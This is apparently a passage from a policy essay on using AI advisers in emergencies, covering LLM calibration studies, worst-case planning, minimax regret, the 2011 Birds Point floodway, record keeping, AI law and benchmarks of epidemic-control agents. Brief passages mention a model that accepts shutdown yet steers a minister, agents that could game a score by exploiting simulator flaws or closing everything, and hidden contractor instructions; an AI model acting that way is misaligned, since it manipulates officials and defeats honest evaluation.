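An AI adviser can misstate a risk when it turns someone else's probability words into numbers. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 language models to assign numbers to 11 such expressions. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but mostly gave higher numbers, including for "unlikely". The gap was largest for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%. If an epidemiologist writes that a severe epidemic is "possible" and the adviser turns that into "about 50%", it reports a forecast the epidemiologist didn't make. The adviser should quote the word and ask the epidemiologist for a number.

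*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. If a well-calibrated adviser gives each of 100 events a 70% chance, about 70 of them happen. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on a mix of tasks. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people are.

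One task was to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age. When the guess had to be right to within a year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34%, but the true probability was under 10%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did far better on the task as a whole, with an average confidence of 53.5% and an average score of 54.2%.

More recent models vary widely in calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been in a particular place. The best two models matched a human volunteer on a measure that penalises confident errors. Five scored worse than someone who guessed every answer and said they were guessing. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, so a ministry cannot infer good calibration from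 a model's general ability.

Models can still make large errors when estimating their chances of solving very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose unsolved geometry conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. On the 87 that were valid and still open, its average estimate was 62%, but it settled only 9, or about 10%. Some of this gap comes from selection, since a model that picks problems by its own estimates will pick many that it has overestimated. Its ranking was more useful than its percentages, as it settled 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or above and only 5 of the other 70.

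Mathematics is very different from epidemics, but the models' forecasting record is also mixed. ForecastBench is a test made up mostly of yes-or-no questions about real events. Several AI systems have matched "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records, on this test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). In *Not So Fast*, the forecasting company Good Judgment objects that the human forecasts date from 2024. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the dispute, but the institute lists the same weakness.

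Crisis advice also needs ranges for quantities such as the number of people who will be infected in ten weeks. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable models gave worse ranges for quantities that grow ever faster and may then suddenly stop. They showed models the rising part of simulated epidemics and asked for five-point forecasts, from a low figure to a high one. The more capable models followed the growth more closely and raised their high figure with it, so that figure was far too high when the epidemic turned. When steady growth was followed by the same kind of fall, the more capable models did better.

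Similarly, on real data for measles in the United States from 1928 to 1962, more capable models forecast better two weeks ahead but worse at 16 to 20 weeks. Telling the models that the data showed Covid-19 in a named country reversed the pattern, but this may only reflect memorized information about how Covid-19 went, which would not help with a new infection. For hyperinflation, naming the subject made no difference. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, noted that a currency reform might end Brazil's 1980s inflation but still followed the trend, giving a middle estimate about seven million times too high.

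Later models may do better, and developers may be able to make models' stated confidence more accurate. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models whose internal activity contained a better estimate of their accuracy than the confidence they stated. Adjusting the stated confidence to match that estimate cut calibration errors to between a quarter and a seventh of their former size. But a ministry that rents a model over the internet usually cannot make this adjustment itself, because it has no access to the model's internal activity.

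For now, the 25% should come from epidemiologists' models or from a forecasting system with a tested record on similar questions. If the adviser has to supply a probability itself, it should label the figure as its own rough judgement. Otherwise the official will trust it as much as figures in the same table that a team of modellers has spent a week checking.

### The reasonable worst case

When British officials cannot trust any single forecast, their standard practice is to plan for a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is pessimistic but leaves out disasters so improbable that preparing for them would waste resources. According to GO-Science, the government's emergency committee had adopted such a scenario for Covid-19 by 29 January 2020, with more than 800,000 deaths, compared with SAGE's later figure of 520,000.

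Birch accepts that, in what he calls operational planning, a government prepared for the worst case is also prepared for anything milder. A hospital that has ordered enough oxygen for the worst case will have enough for a mild one. But he thinks this reasoning fails when the worst-case scenario determines strategy, and that this happened in Britain in early 2020.

SAGE made the very pessimistic assumptions that no vaccine or effective treatment would arrive in time, that contact tracing would stop working above 50 cases a week, and that people could keep up restrictions for at most 13 weeks. It therefore feared that the virus would return in full force after a strict lockdown. If even one of the assumptions about vaccines, treatments and tracing was false, suppression could be much better than a strategy designed for the worst case.

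In other respects the scenario was too optimistic. SAGE assumed that each infected person would infect 2.4 others if nothing was done. A study in *The Lancet* had already estimated 2.7, and researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had put it between 4.7 and 6.6. Even the smaller difference matters, because after five rounds of infection one case leads to about 80 new cases at 2.4 and about 143 at 2.7. SAGE also expected its monitoring to reveal an epidemic 9 to 11 weeks before the peak. Both assumptions made it seem that the government had time to wait.

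Birch proposes that a worst-case scenario should be pessimistic about everything that matters. He acknowledges that such a scenario looks far-fetched as a whole. If five independent assumptions each have a 1-in-10 chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 1 in 100,000. He answers that each assumption need only be a serious possibility by itself. That is reasonable for a stress test, but the scenario's low overall probability is a strong reason for his other proposal, that strategy should be based on a wide range of scenarios.

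The government's next worst-case scenario, from July 2020, made an odder assumption, that measures in mid-September would stop infections from growing. Advisers had agreed on this with ministers, who then failed to take strong enough measures. An AI adviser could catch such problems by listing every assumption in a scenario, with the range experts consider possible and who chose the figure.

### Naming the regrets

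Since no plan works well against every game-changer, Birch asks advisers to say which ones they have set aside. An adviser who recommends closing schools should add that the closure would harm children without any benefit if most people had already caught the virus without symptoms, and explain why relying on that possibility would be an extraordinary gamble. In March 2020, when SAGE preferred moderate measures to suppression, it should have warned that this might lead to tens of thousands of deaths that earlier, stricter action would have prevented.

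When an adviser warns that an action might prove regrettable, explaining why matters as much as the warning. Almost any action would be regrettable in some conceivable case, so a bare list of such cases would give a nervous official an excuse to do nothing. Major developments can also favour either side of a trade-off. A vaccine would make a government glad it had suppressed the virus, but a more lethal variant might make it wish that more people had already gained immunity.

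An option's *regret* is how much worse it turns out than the best option would have been in the same circumstances, and it can also be expressed as a number. Suppose the head of the regional government values preventing a death at £2m. The total loss under B in a severe epidemic is then £2bn plus £16bn for the deaths.

| Option | Loss if mild | Loss if severe | Expected loss | Regret if mild | Regret if severe |
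|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £6.5bn | £30.5bn | £12.5bn | £0.5bn | £15.7bn |
| B | £6.0bn | £18.0bn | £9.0bn | £0 | £3.2bn |
| C | £8.4bn | £14.8bn | £10.0bn | £2.4bn | £0 |

B has the lowest expected loss. But an official who follows *minimax regret*, the rule of choosing the option that minimises the largest possible regret, would choose C. Its largest regret is £2.4bn, compared with £3.2bn for B and £15.7bn for A. The two rules lead to different choices even with the same figures for deaths and costs and the same value for preventing a death.

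### Which rule to use

Minimising expected loss makes sense for a government that faces many risks, because good and bad outcomes can even out across them. It also uses everything the modellers know, including their 25% estimate. If they raised that estimate above about 43%, C would have the lower expected loss and both rules would favour it.

Minimax regret does not use probabilities, which makes it attractive when nobody trusts the 25% estimate. This is also its main weakness, because it would still pick C if the chance of a severe epidemic were only 1%, even though C's expected loss would then be about £2.3bn higher than B's.

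Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change which option the rule picks. For example, a drug programme might cost £1bn and work well only in a mild epidemic, with 2,000 deaths if the epidemic is mild and 17,000 if it is severe. Its £5bn loss in a mild epidemic would be the lowest of any option, so C's largest regret would rise to £3.4bn. B's would stay at £3.2bn, so the rule would now pick B. It seems strange for whether workplaces close for six weeks to depend on a drug programme that was rejected.

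The rule depends entirely on the extreme cases, which are the hardest to estimate. If the estimated deaths in a severe epidemic were 7,000 under B and 4,000 under C, instead of 8,000 and 4,400, B's largest regret would fall to £2bn and the rule would select B. Merrill and colleagues' results suggest that language models may exaggerate these high figures, so an adviser should not apply the rule to a severe case it has estimated by itself.

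Caution can still be reasonable despite these objections. The region will face this epidemic only once, and a government may accept a worse average outcome to limit its worst mistake, as people do when they buy insurance. Choosing C over B raises the expected loss by £1bn but removes the risk of a £3.2bn regret. Whether to accept this trade-off is a value judgement about risk, separate from the judgement about what preventing a death is worth.

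The best option depends on both the value placed on preventing a death and how cautious the official wants to be. Under the expected-loss rule, the best option changes at £0.6m and £2.67m per death prevented. Under minimax regret, it changes at about £0.4m and £1.8m. The British workplace value of £2.264m falls between the two upper thresholds, so an official who adopted it would still have to decide how cautious to be. The adviser should tell the official when the two rules lead to different options, but need not mention the rules otherwise.

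Most officials will find the regrets easier to judge when they are expressed in deaths and pounds. If the epidemic turns out to be mild, for instance, the regret of choosing C is having paid £5m for each extra death prevented.

### The value of waiting and the cost of delay

Officials who are unsure often want to wait for better data. The table shows the most such data could be worth. If the official could learn tonight whether the epidemic will be mild or severe, they would choose B if mild and C if severe. The expected loss would be 75% of £6.0bn plus 25% of £14.8bn, or £8.2bn, which is £0.8bn less than if they chose B now. At £2m per death, £0.8bn is equivalent to 400 deaths, so waiting for certain knowledge is worthwhile only if the delay adds fewer than 400 expected deaths and does no other harm.

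If a week's delay adds 1,000 expected deaths, as in the earlier example, waiting a week does £2bn of harm for at most £0.8bn of benefit. Real studies can also be wrong. One that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever course the epidemic is taking, would be worth about £0.28bn, the equivalent of preventing 140 deaths.

Delay does the most harm when a threat is growing fast, as Covid-19 was in March 2020. Waiting can be the right choice when officials know how much time they have. If a storm is three days away and evacuating a hospital takes one day, officials can wait for another day's forecast with little added risk, and may spare frail patients a dangerous journey. The adviser should state the latest time an evacuation can start, because officials who wait past it have in effect decided to keep the patients in the hospital.

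An official can often act and learn at the same time. Suppose the region introduces B tonight and moves to C in a week if hospital data show that the epidemic is severe. Assume this plan would cost £6.4bn in total and lead to 5,200 deaths in the severe case, because C starts late. The loss is £16.8bn if the epidemic is severe and £6.0bn if it is mild, so the expected loss is £8.7bn and the largest regret is £2.0bn. On these figures, the staged plan has a lower expected loss than B and a lower largest regret than C, so the official no longer has to choose between the two rules.

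If the late start led to more than 5,400 deaths, however, C's largest regret would again be the smaller one. The data must also arrive in time. *Chapter 5* notes that estimates of how fast Covid-19 was spreading described transmission two to three weeks earlier. According to GO-Science, the advisers who planned England's exit from lockdown in 2021 allowed about five weeks between steps to see the effect of each one. A one-week review could use hospital tests of how dangerous the infection is, but it would therefore come too early to show whether B was working. The plan also assumes that ministers will tighten restrictions when the data warrant it, and in September 2020 they delayed doing so. The government should fix the trigger and the review date when it announces B.

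### A short briefing

For the head of the regional government, the adviser could put all of this into a note that takes about a minute and a half to read:

> **The decision is due by 8pm. The options are B, C, or B with a review in seven days.** The chance of a severe epidemic is about 25%. Three modelling teams estimate 15%, 20% and 40%, and this system has not changed their figures. B costs £2bn and would lead to about 2,000 deaths if the epidemic is mild and 8,000 if it is severe. C costs £6bn and would lead to about 1,200 deaths if it is mild and 4,400 if it is severe. Choosing C therefore means paying £4bn more to prevent 800 deaths in a mild epidemic or 3,600 in a severe one. At your figure of £2m per death prevented, B is better on average under all three teams' estimates. C is better if you most want to avoid a very bad mistake. Starting B tonight and moving to C next week if hospital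 tests show a severe course does better than either, but only if you are prepared to make that move. Waiting a week before acting would add about 1,000 deaths, and no result due by then would justify the delay. The models leave out new drugs and new variants. An effective drug within two months would favour C, because fewer people would have been infected before it arrived, while a large second wave after reopening would favour B.

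The note omits A because, at the official's figure of £2m per death, B has a lower loss whether the epidemic is mild or severe. An official who changes that figure needs a new note, because A should be included again if the figure is low enough. The note's only instruction, "Do not wait", also depends on the figure. At £2m per death, the harm of a week's delay is more than twice the maximum value of any new information.

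## Who sets the aims and answers for the choice

The briefing note in the epidemic example depends on a figure from the head of the regional government, who would spend £2m to prevent a death. Without that figure, the adviser could not have left out option A or said that waiting was a mistake. An adviser therefore has to learn what the official wants to achieve. British scientists in 2020 often had to work without knowing this.

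### Requests for advice during Covid-19

Hallett found that some of the government's requests for scientific advice were too narrow and others too broad. Vallance said that officials often asked questions "too granular for the evidence that was available", and that requests to model very specific scenarios overwhelmed SAGE's modelling group. The chair of SAGE's behavioural science group found some early requests "unclear or vague". Scientists had to ask officials what they meant, which delayed the advice. Departments also sent requests straight to SAGE's sub-groups, sometimes with "almost impossible timescales". Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, thought that senior scientists and policymakers should have sorted all the requests in one place from early on.

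Advisers did not always understand the government's aims or its "red lines", the limits it would not cross, so they modelled a cautious range of measures. This is partly why John Edmunds's group was slow to study lockdowns. In Wales, Robert Hoyle, the head of the government's science office, asked at his first meeting what the strategy was. It was essentially to reduce harm, and he "was never convinced that it was any clearer than that". That aim does not help anyone choose between B and C, because each reduces one harm and increases another.

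From December 2020, the head of the Covid-19 Taskforce attended SAGE's meetings, which gave the modellers a better idea of "what could be conceivable policy". But advisers who know what ministers will consider may stop studying anything else. Scotland's advisory group had some protection against this because it could choose its own subjects. It gave unrequested advice eight times, and its chair considered this freedom a strength.

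### What an AI adviser should ask first

An AI adviser can put its questions in one message, and an official can answer them in a minute or two:

- What are you deciding, and when must you announce it?
- Which harm do you most want to prevent, and what would you give up to prevent it?
- Is there an outcome you could not accept, such as more than a certain number of deaths?
- Which measures have you ruled out, and why?

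The reason for ruling out a measure matters because some obstacles can change. A shortage of police may last a month, while a minister's fear of bad headlines may disappear once the minister sees the death toll.

The adviser should respect a red line but state the consequences of keeping it. If the official rules out option C because the public would never accept it, the adviser can concentrate on A and B and add one sentence: "Compared with B, C would cost £4bn more and prevent about 1,500 expected deaths, or 3,600 in a severe epidemic." A similar sentence about lockdown in early March 2020 might have led ministers to ask whether the public would really find lockdown unacceptable.

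Limits can also conflict. If the official wants fewer than 5,000 deaths even in a severe epidemic but will spend no more than £3bn, no option meets both limits. B would exceed the limit on deaths by 3,000, and C would exceed the budget by £3bn. Starting with B and moving to C after a week would exceed both, with 5,200 deaths in a severe epidemic and a cost of £6.4bn. The adviser should report the conflict and ask the official which limit to relax, because that is a value judgement.

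### When officials will not state a priority

Officials may have good reasons for not setting a priority. A cabinet may disagree about its aims, and few politicians want to be quoted putting a price on a life. The adviser should then give conditional advice and record that nobody set a priority. It can also quote an aim the government has already published, such as a promise to keep hospitals open, and ask whether it still applies. But it should not guess an aim from the official's party or tone, since the official might mistake the guess for government policy.

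Some steps make sense whatever the priority. The region could warn employers tonight that closures are possible, for example, and start hospital tests of how dangerous the infection is. The adviser should also say what will happen if nobody decides. If the region already has light measures, missing the 8pm deadline means choosing option A for at least another day.

### Unlawful and discriminatory aims

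If an official asks the adviser to prioritize districts that voted for the governing party, or to leave migrants out of the count of expected deaths, the adviser should refuse to rank the options that way and explain why. It should still supply a table that counts every resident equally, because refusing all help would leave the whole region worse off.

Treating groups differently is not always discrimination. Offering a vaccine to old people first can be justified if they are most likely to die, and Britain's Equality Act 2010 allows different treatment by age when it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The adviser therefore needs to ask the reason for the difference before it objects. If the law is unclear, it should refer the question to a government lawyer and continue with any work that doesn't depend on the answer.

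Aims that mention no group can also be unfair. An instruction to save the most valuable property, for example, would repeatedly sacrifice poor districts. The Cabinet Office says the UK government is preparing to bring into force a duty in England requiring certain public bodies to consider how their strategic decisions could reduce inequalities linked to socio-economic disadvantage. However, the government does not plan to make children's rights assessments compulsory, because they might become "a mechanical recitation of points".

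An AI adviser could write such an assessment in a minute, so officials could no longer say they had no time for one. But mechanical assessments would also become more likely. The adviser would help more by naming the group an option would hurt most and suggesting a change that would protect it.

### The Birds Point floodway

Governments can settle some choices between harms before an emergency. Cairo, Illinois, is a small city where the Ohio River joins the Mississippi. Across the Mississippi in Missouri, a levee at Birds Point protects about 130,000 acres of farmland. After a disastrous flood in 1927, Congress made this land a *floodway*, an area the government may deliberately flood to lower the river elsewhere. A Missouri congressman objected that his constituents did not want to become "the dumping ground to protect Cairo".

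*Birds Point-New Madrid Floodway* (2011), a paper by the Army Corps of Engineers, which manages the river, describes what followed. The government paid an average of $17 an acre for the right to flood the land, but did not finish buying until 1942. When it first used the floodway in 1937, some residents took up arms to stop it. The Corps' chief then told Congress that he no longer considered any plan satisfactory if it meant deliberately flooding people's homes, even if the government had paid for the right to do so.

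The plan remained, and since 1986 it has tied each step to the height of the river at Cairo. At 56 feet, barges set out with the equipment. Between 59 and 60 feet, crews fill pipes in the levee with explosives. If forecasters expect the river to keep rising, the president of the Mississippi River Commission orders the explosion before the water reaches 61 feet.

In April 2011 the river approached those heights, and Missouri sued to stop the Corps. The state argued that the Corps had not accounted for changes in property values on each side, according to Truthdig's *How the Army Corps’ Hesitation Nearly Destroyed a City*, a reprint of a 2018 newsroom investigation. But an appeals court had ruled in 1984 that the law left this decision to the Corps. A district court heard witnesses and refused Missouri's request, and the appeals court also refused it on 30 April, according to a filing by the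 Illinois Attorney General (2011). The Supreme Court also declined to intervene.

The decision belonged to Major General Michael Walsh, the commission's president. Senior officials urged him at least three times to load the explosives or speed up preparations, and each time he waited. A history commissioned by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers gives some of his reasons. An expert on the plan had advised him not to load the explosives unless he meant to use them, and his chief engineer thought the levees could hold if conditions did not get worse.

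Walsh ordered the loading on the afternoon of 1 May, with the river almost at 60 feet, but lightning delayed the crews until the next morning. Forecasters then raised the expected peak from 61.5 to 63.5 feet. According to USGS's *New Madrid Floodway before and after breach*, the Corps blew up the levee at 10:03pm on 2 May, and the river near Cairo fell by almost half a foot within an hour. Cairo's defences held.

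### Who lost what

Economists estimated the crop losses at $85m and the wider economic loss at more than $156m, without counting damage to buildings and roads. The water destroyed about 20,000 acres of wheat, but farmers replanted up to 95% of the flooded land that year, an agronomist told Insurance Journal (2011).

Pinhook, a town of fewer than 50 people, did not recover. Black sharecroppers had founded it on floodway land in the 1940s because nobody would sell them land elsewhere. Its residents left before the explosion, and the flood ruined their homes. Three years later, Shedd and Rinehart found wheat growing in the floodway and an abandoned house in Pinhook with thistles in its yard.

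The delay also did damage around Cairo, where nearly 200 buildings flooded. According to a state report quoted by Truthdig, 41 of them would have escaped if the Corps had acted when the river was one foot lower.

The benefit is harder to measure. The Southeast Missourian (2012) reported the Corps' estimate that opening the floodway had prevented more than $112bn of damage across the river system. KRCU's *More Than $2.8B In Damages From 2011 Flood* (2013) put the figure at $234bn, but that covered the Corps' whole system of levees and floodwalls. An adviser should not compare either figure with the farmers' losses without an estimate of what would have happened if the floodway had stayed closed and the rest of the system had worked.

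### How far a standing plan helps

The plan removes one objection to firm recommendations, which is that they create an accountability gap. Congress had decided that the farmland should flood before the city, and the government had paid the owners. When Walsh's officers told him to load the explosives, they were applying an aim set by elected representatives. An AI adviser could have given the same advice for the same reason.

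But the plan did not prevent delay. Walsh had firm recommendations, a written trigger and engineers to explain the danger, and he still waited. Birch fears that ministers will wait if their advisers recommend nothing. Walsh's is only one case, but it shows that a firm recommendation does not guarantee fast action either.

Charles Camillo, who wrote the Corps' history, told reporters that the thresholds leave room for judgement about forecasts and how fast the river is rising. That is a good defence of Walsh's caution about setting off the explosives, which nobody could undo, but a weaker one of his delay in loading them, because the Corps had designed the system so that crews could safely remove them. An adviser should say which steps officials can reverse, and press hardest for those when time is short.

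Jo Ann Emerson, the farmers' congresswoman, thought the Corps had opened the floodway too soon. She wanted the Corps to have two or three alternatives ready when it made the decision, and preferred to let the river flow over the levee naturally. The commission had endorsed a plan of that kind in 1992, but it required $140m of improvements to other flood defences, and Congress never authorised it. An adviser in 2011 could have listed that plan as an option, but nobody could have carried it out safely by the next day.

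Plans also become outdated. Cairo had more than 15,000 residents when the government chose to protect it and about 2,800 in 2011, while Pinhook did not exist when Congress created the floodway. Some people in Cairo believe that the Corps would have acted faster for a richer, whiter city. Camillo denies that the city's value affected the decision, and the evidence does not settle the matter. A government that relies on a standing plan should regularly check whom it now affects.

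In the epidemic example, the regional government could agree in advance how much it would spend to prevent a death and use that figure to set the probability of a severe epidemic that would trigger C. At £2m per death, the trigger would be 43%, and at the British workplace value it would be about 35%. The adviser could then recommend moving to C as soon as the modellers' estimate passed the trigger. But this works only for an epidemic similar to the one the government planned for. If a new infection mainly killed children, officials would probably want to reconsider the value as well as the probability.

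### Publishing the advice

SAGE did not start publishing its advice until 29 May 2020, more than two months after the first lockdown began. The Inquiry recommended that in future emergencies the UK's governments routinely publish scientific, economic and social advice, and the minutes of expert groups, "at the earliest opportunity". It allowed exceptions for good reasons such as national security, personal safety and commercial confidentiality.

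In its March 2026 reply, the UK government supports openness but promises less. The Cabinet Office says SAGE's papers will appear "as and when appropriate", and that GO-Science will try to publish them as soon as it practicably can. It makes no specific promise to publish economic advice, although the lack of public economic analysis was one of the main complaints about 2020. It also says a government should weigh the risks of sharing advice against factors including the nature of the emergency, how mature the advice is, and public opinion.

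The first two factors are reasonable. If officials had published a warning on a Friday that a particular bank might fail, they could have caused the run they feared. They could still have published it once the bank was safe or closed. Public opinion is a much worse reason for secrecy, because a government would be most tempted to use it after rejecting popular advice or following unpopular advice.

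### What record to keep

People can argue about Walsh's delay because Camillo recorded who advised him and at what hour. An AI adviser could keep such a record automatically. It has to save each answer at the time, since a language model may answer the same question differently the next day. The record should also include the version of the model, the instructions that the government or its contractor gave it, and the data it used. For the epidemic, a public summary could be as short as this:

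> The head of the regional government asked for advice at 4.10pm. The aim was to prevent deaths where this costs less than £2m each, and no measures were ruled out. The estimated chance of a severe epidemic was 25%, the average of three modelling teams' estimates. The advice was to choose B and move to C in seven days if tests show a severe course. The decision at 7.40pm was to follow this advice. The reason given was that the region should pay for C only if the epidemic is severe. The head of the regional government answers for this decision.

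The full record should include disagreement. SAGE's minutes gave a consensus view and left out minority opinions, and one modeller, Mark Woolhouse, told the Inquiry that this probably gave ministers too few options. The record should also include every version of the official's question, because an official who rephrased it six times until the system recommended option A has not received independent advice.

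But if officials expect newspapers to print every half-formed question they ask, they may turn to personal accounts that leave no official record. The government could instead publish the summary quickly and keep the full exchange for auditors, courts and later inquiries.

The Corps' history does not mention Pinhook, and Camillo explained that he had been following the agency's top officials. Even a complete log from an AI adviser would likewise omit people whom neither the official nor the system had thought about, so it cannot replace evidence from residents.

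### What the law requires

Current European and American rules cover only some crisis advice. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest duties on a list of high-risk uses, including prioritizing emergency calls and triaging emergency patients. General advice on whether to close workplaces is probably not on the list. For a listed use, a public body must have trained people oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assess its effects on fundamental rights before first using it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

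The six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for a crisis. In November 2025, Hallett published her findings on decisions made in early 2020. A government that had deleted its logs after six months could not have shown her what its system had advised.

An April 2025 White House memorandum requires US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and keep people in charge. A system counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. An agency could avoid these duties by arguing that the AI's briefing was one influence among many. The memorandum does not bind state governors or county emergency managers, who make many of the decisions in a disaster.

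Under an executive order of July 2025, developers of language models that federal agencies buy should not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an AI adviser uses a disputed value for preventing a death, the rule is a good reason to print that value in the briefing instead of hiding it in the system's instructions.

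### Principles for officials and rules for models

No law on either side of the Atlantic tells an official how to work with an AI adviser on a choice between B and C. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, offer five principles for policymakers:

- *Control:* people decide what the model does, and can still do the work without it.
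- *Rigour:* they treat its output as unverified until they have checked it against the original sources.
- *Accountability:* a named person answers for each decision to which the model contributes.
- *Fairness:* they look for people and views that the model has left out or misrepresented.
- *Transparency:* they disclose how they used the model, and say more if it affected the substance than if it only improved the wording.

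The principles are for policymaking in general, and rigour is the hardest to apply in an emergency because nobody can check every figure in ten minutes. Staff can check the sources and formulas before a crisis, then concentrate during it on the one or two new numbers that could change the choice. Control also takes preparation, because the region still needs a spreadsheet and someone who can use it if the network fails or the provider changes its terms.

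Developers' published rules cover the model's behaviour instead. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, the models should by default give balanced information on contested questions, avoid loaded words, and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. OpenAI's Model Spec also makes an objective point of view the default. Both would normally lead a model to give conditional advice on B and C.

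These rules address human control for a different purpose than the CRAFT principles do. Fourie and her colleagues want policymakers to control the policy work. Developers mostly want people to be able to correct a model or shut it down. A model could accept every shutdown order and still steer a minister towards C.

According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must fail at a task if the only alternative is to work around the rules. If an official's limits on deaths and spending conflicted, an adviser following the code would report the conflict instead of quietly breaking one limit. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it shows what the company intends and not how its models behave. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI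 Reporting Framework* describes extra internal review for uses that could seriously affect people's safety or rights. Crisis advice would presumably qualify, but the reviewers answer to the company and not to voters in the affected region.

Developers' rules also leave a practical risk for governments. Anthropic and OpenAI generally let the organisation that builds a product on their models set instructions that its users cannot override. A contractor could tell the region's adviser to "give priority to keeping businesses open", and the head of the regional government might never see that instruction. The government should approve these instructions itself, show them to every official who uses the adviser, and publish them with the name of the person who signed them off.

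## How to test an AI adviser

A government can approve every instruction given to its AI adviser and still not know how the adviser will behave in an emergency, so it has to test the adviser beforehand. Researchers have tested language models on simulated epidemics, policy documents and moral dilemmas, but few of these tests measure how well a model presents a choice between harms.

### Simulated epidemics

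Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants*, asked whether language models could have slowed Covid-19 in the United States between April and December 2020. In their main experiment, five states, including Texas and Arizona, each had their own agent. An agent is a language model that makes a series of decisions and sees the results of each. The agents exchanged information and chose how to spread out arrivals from the other states over the following six weeks. An agent could let in fewer travellers early and more later, but not change the total. The researchers then calculated infections and deaths with a mathematical model of the epidemic.

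The agents were told to "slow disease spread". Their schedules led to 25.7% fewer infections and 34.0% fewer deaths than the states' real policies. Simple travel rules based on expert experience also beat the real policies, though by a smaller margin, and random schedules did worse.

These effects are large for rescheduling journeys, but the agents had information that no official had in 2020. Their prompts included the real volume of travel for the coming weeks, which the researchers took from later records. The score counted infections, deaths and how evenly the states shared the improvement, but no economic or social harm. Shi and colleagues kept total travel constant partly to make the policies economically plausible. Delaying travel can still do economic harm, though, because a worker who cannot reach a job in June may lose it even if the border is open in July.

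*EpiWorld* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) let a language model choose among many more measures, such as closing schools and requiring masks, to minimise hospital admissions. The model could test each plan on a neural network trained to predict how an epidemic develops under different policies, and it kept notes on what had worked. On US data from the Omicron wave of early 2022, its plans led to 59.3% fewer predicted admissions over eight weeks than the real policies. The best of the three methods it was compared with, a reinforcement learning system (one that learns by trial and error), reduced them by 37.5%.

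A plan could score well here by exploiting mistakes in the neural network, so the researchers also tested plans for an artificial Covid-19 epidemic in the separate simulator that had generated it. The language model still came first, reducing admissions by 25.5%, compared with 14.7% for the best rival. The researchers could not check the 59.3% figure this way because it concerned the real Omicron wave, which nobody can rerun.

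Memon and colleagues acknowledge that the system's goals do not include economic and political constraints. The system accounted for social harm only through fixed rules, based on public health guidance, about how strict a measure the situation could justify. At least one competing method, which evolved its plans through a process like natural selection, was trained with a penalty for strict measures. The final comparison left out that penalty, so a method that had learned to avoid some restrictions got no credit for doing so.

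*AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* (Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan, 2026) tested something close to the trade-off between lives and livelihoods. A language model played the mayor of a city of a million people and set the level of business restrictions each week. It was told that business and public health both mattered and that it should keep the city open when feasible. Adding a paragraph to the prompt about how epidemics grow and how people react to them cut the year's cases by about a third in the simpler version of the simulated city. Averaging the decisions of ten mayors who weren't given that paragraph raised cases by about a third.

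But the researchers measured only cases, forecasting errors and the reduction in transmission. In their model, each infected person infects about two others if the city is open and 0.4 if it is fully closed. A mayor who closed everything in week six and never reopened would therefore have had few cases and an excellent score, even though she ignored half of her instructions.

Under any of these scoring systems, option C would beat B in the epidemic example whether it cost £6bn or £600bn. The studies are good evidence that language models can help to control a simulated disease, but they provide little evidence of how a model would advise someone who also has to consider the cost.

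### Benchmarks for policy advice

Most policy benchmarks test skills other than presenting trade-offs. *PolicyLLM* (2026) tests how well models understand American and Chinese public policy. In *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (2026), people and language models graded policy recommendations that three older models had written from evidence. Experts considered most of the recommendations practical, but a practical, relevant and well-written recommendation can still favour one side of a dispute. *POLIS-Bench* (2025) criticised existing benchmarks for not adequately covering trade-offs and conflicting values.

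Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested choices of this kind in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*. Experts wrote 400 foreign policy scenarios, and swapping the countries in them produced 66,473 questions. The researchers recorded what seven models from 2024 recommended, without claiming that any answer was correct. They found that the models often advised China and Russia to act less aggressively than the United States and Britain in the same situation. Those models are now out of date, but a ministry could still use the method by changing the name of the region in the epidemic example and checking whether the advice changes.

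*MoReBench* (2025) is the most relevant benchmark for value conflicts. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas. In 58.6% of them the model advises a person, and in the rest it acts on its own. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about these cases, such as naming someone the decision would affect. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for a serious fault, to +3, for something essential. Another language model checks which criteria an answer meets.

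The benchmark is supposed to reward good reasoning whatever its conclusion. To test this, experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in each of 30 cases. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Thirty cases are too few to rule out a modest bias, but any benchmark for crisis advice should still include a check like this.

In their written reasoning, models were much better at avoiding harmful advice than at weighing considerations. GPT-5 met 85% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice and 52% of those for weighing considerations. Claude Opus 4.1 met only 32% of the criteria for helpfulness, because it often analysed a dilemma from a distance and proposed a "nuanced compromise" without concrete steps, which an official with ten minutes to decide would probably also find unhelpful.

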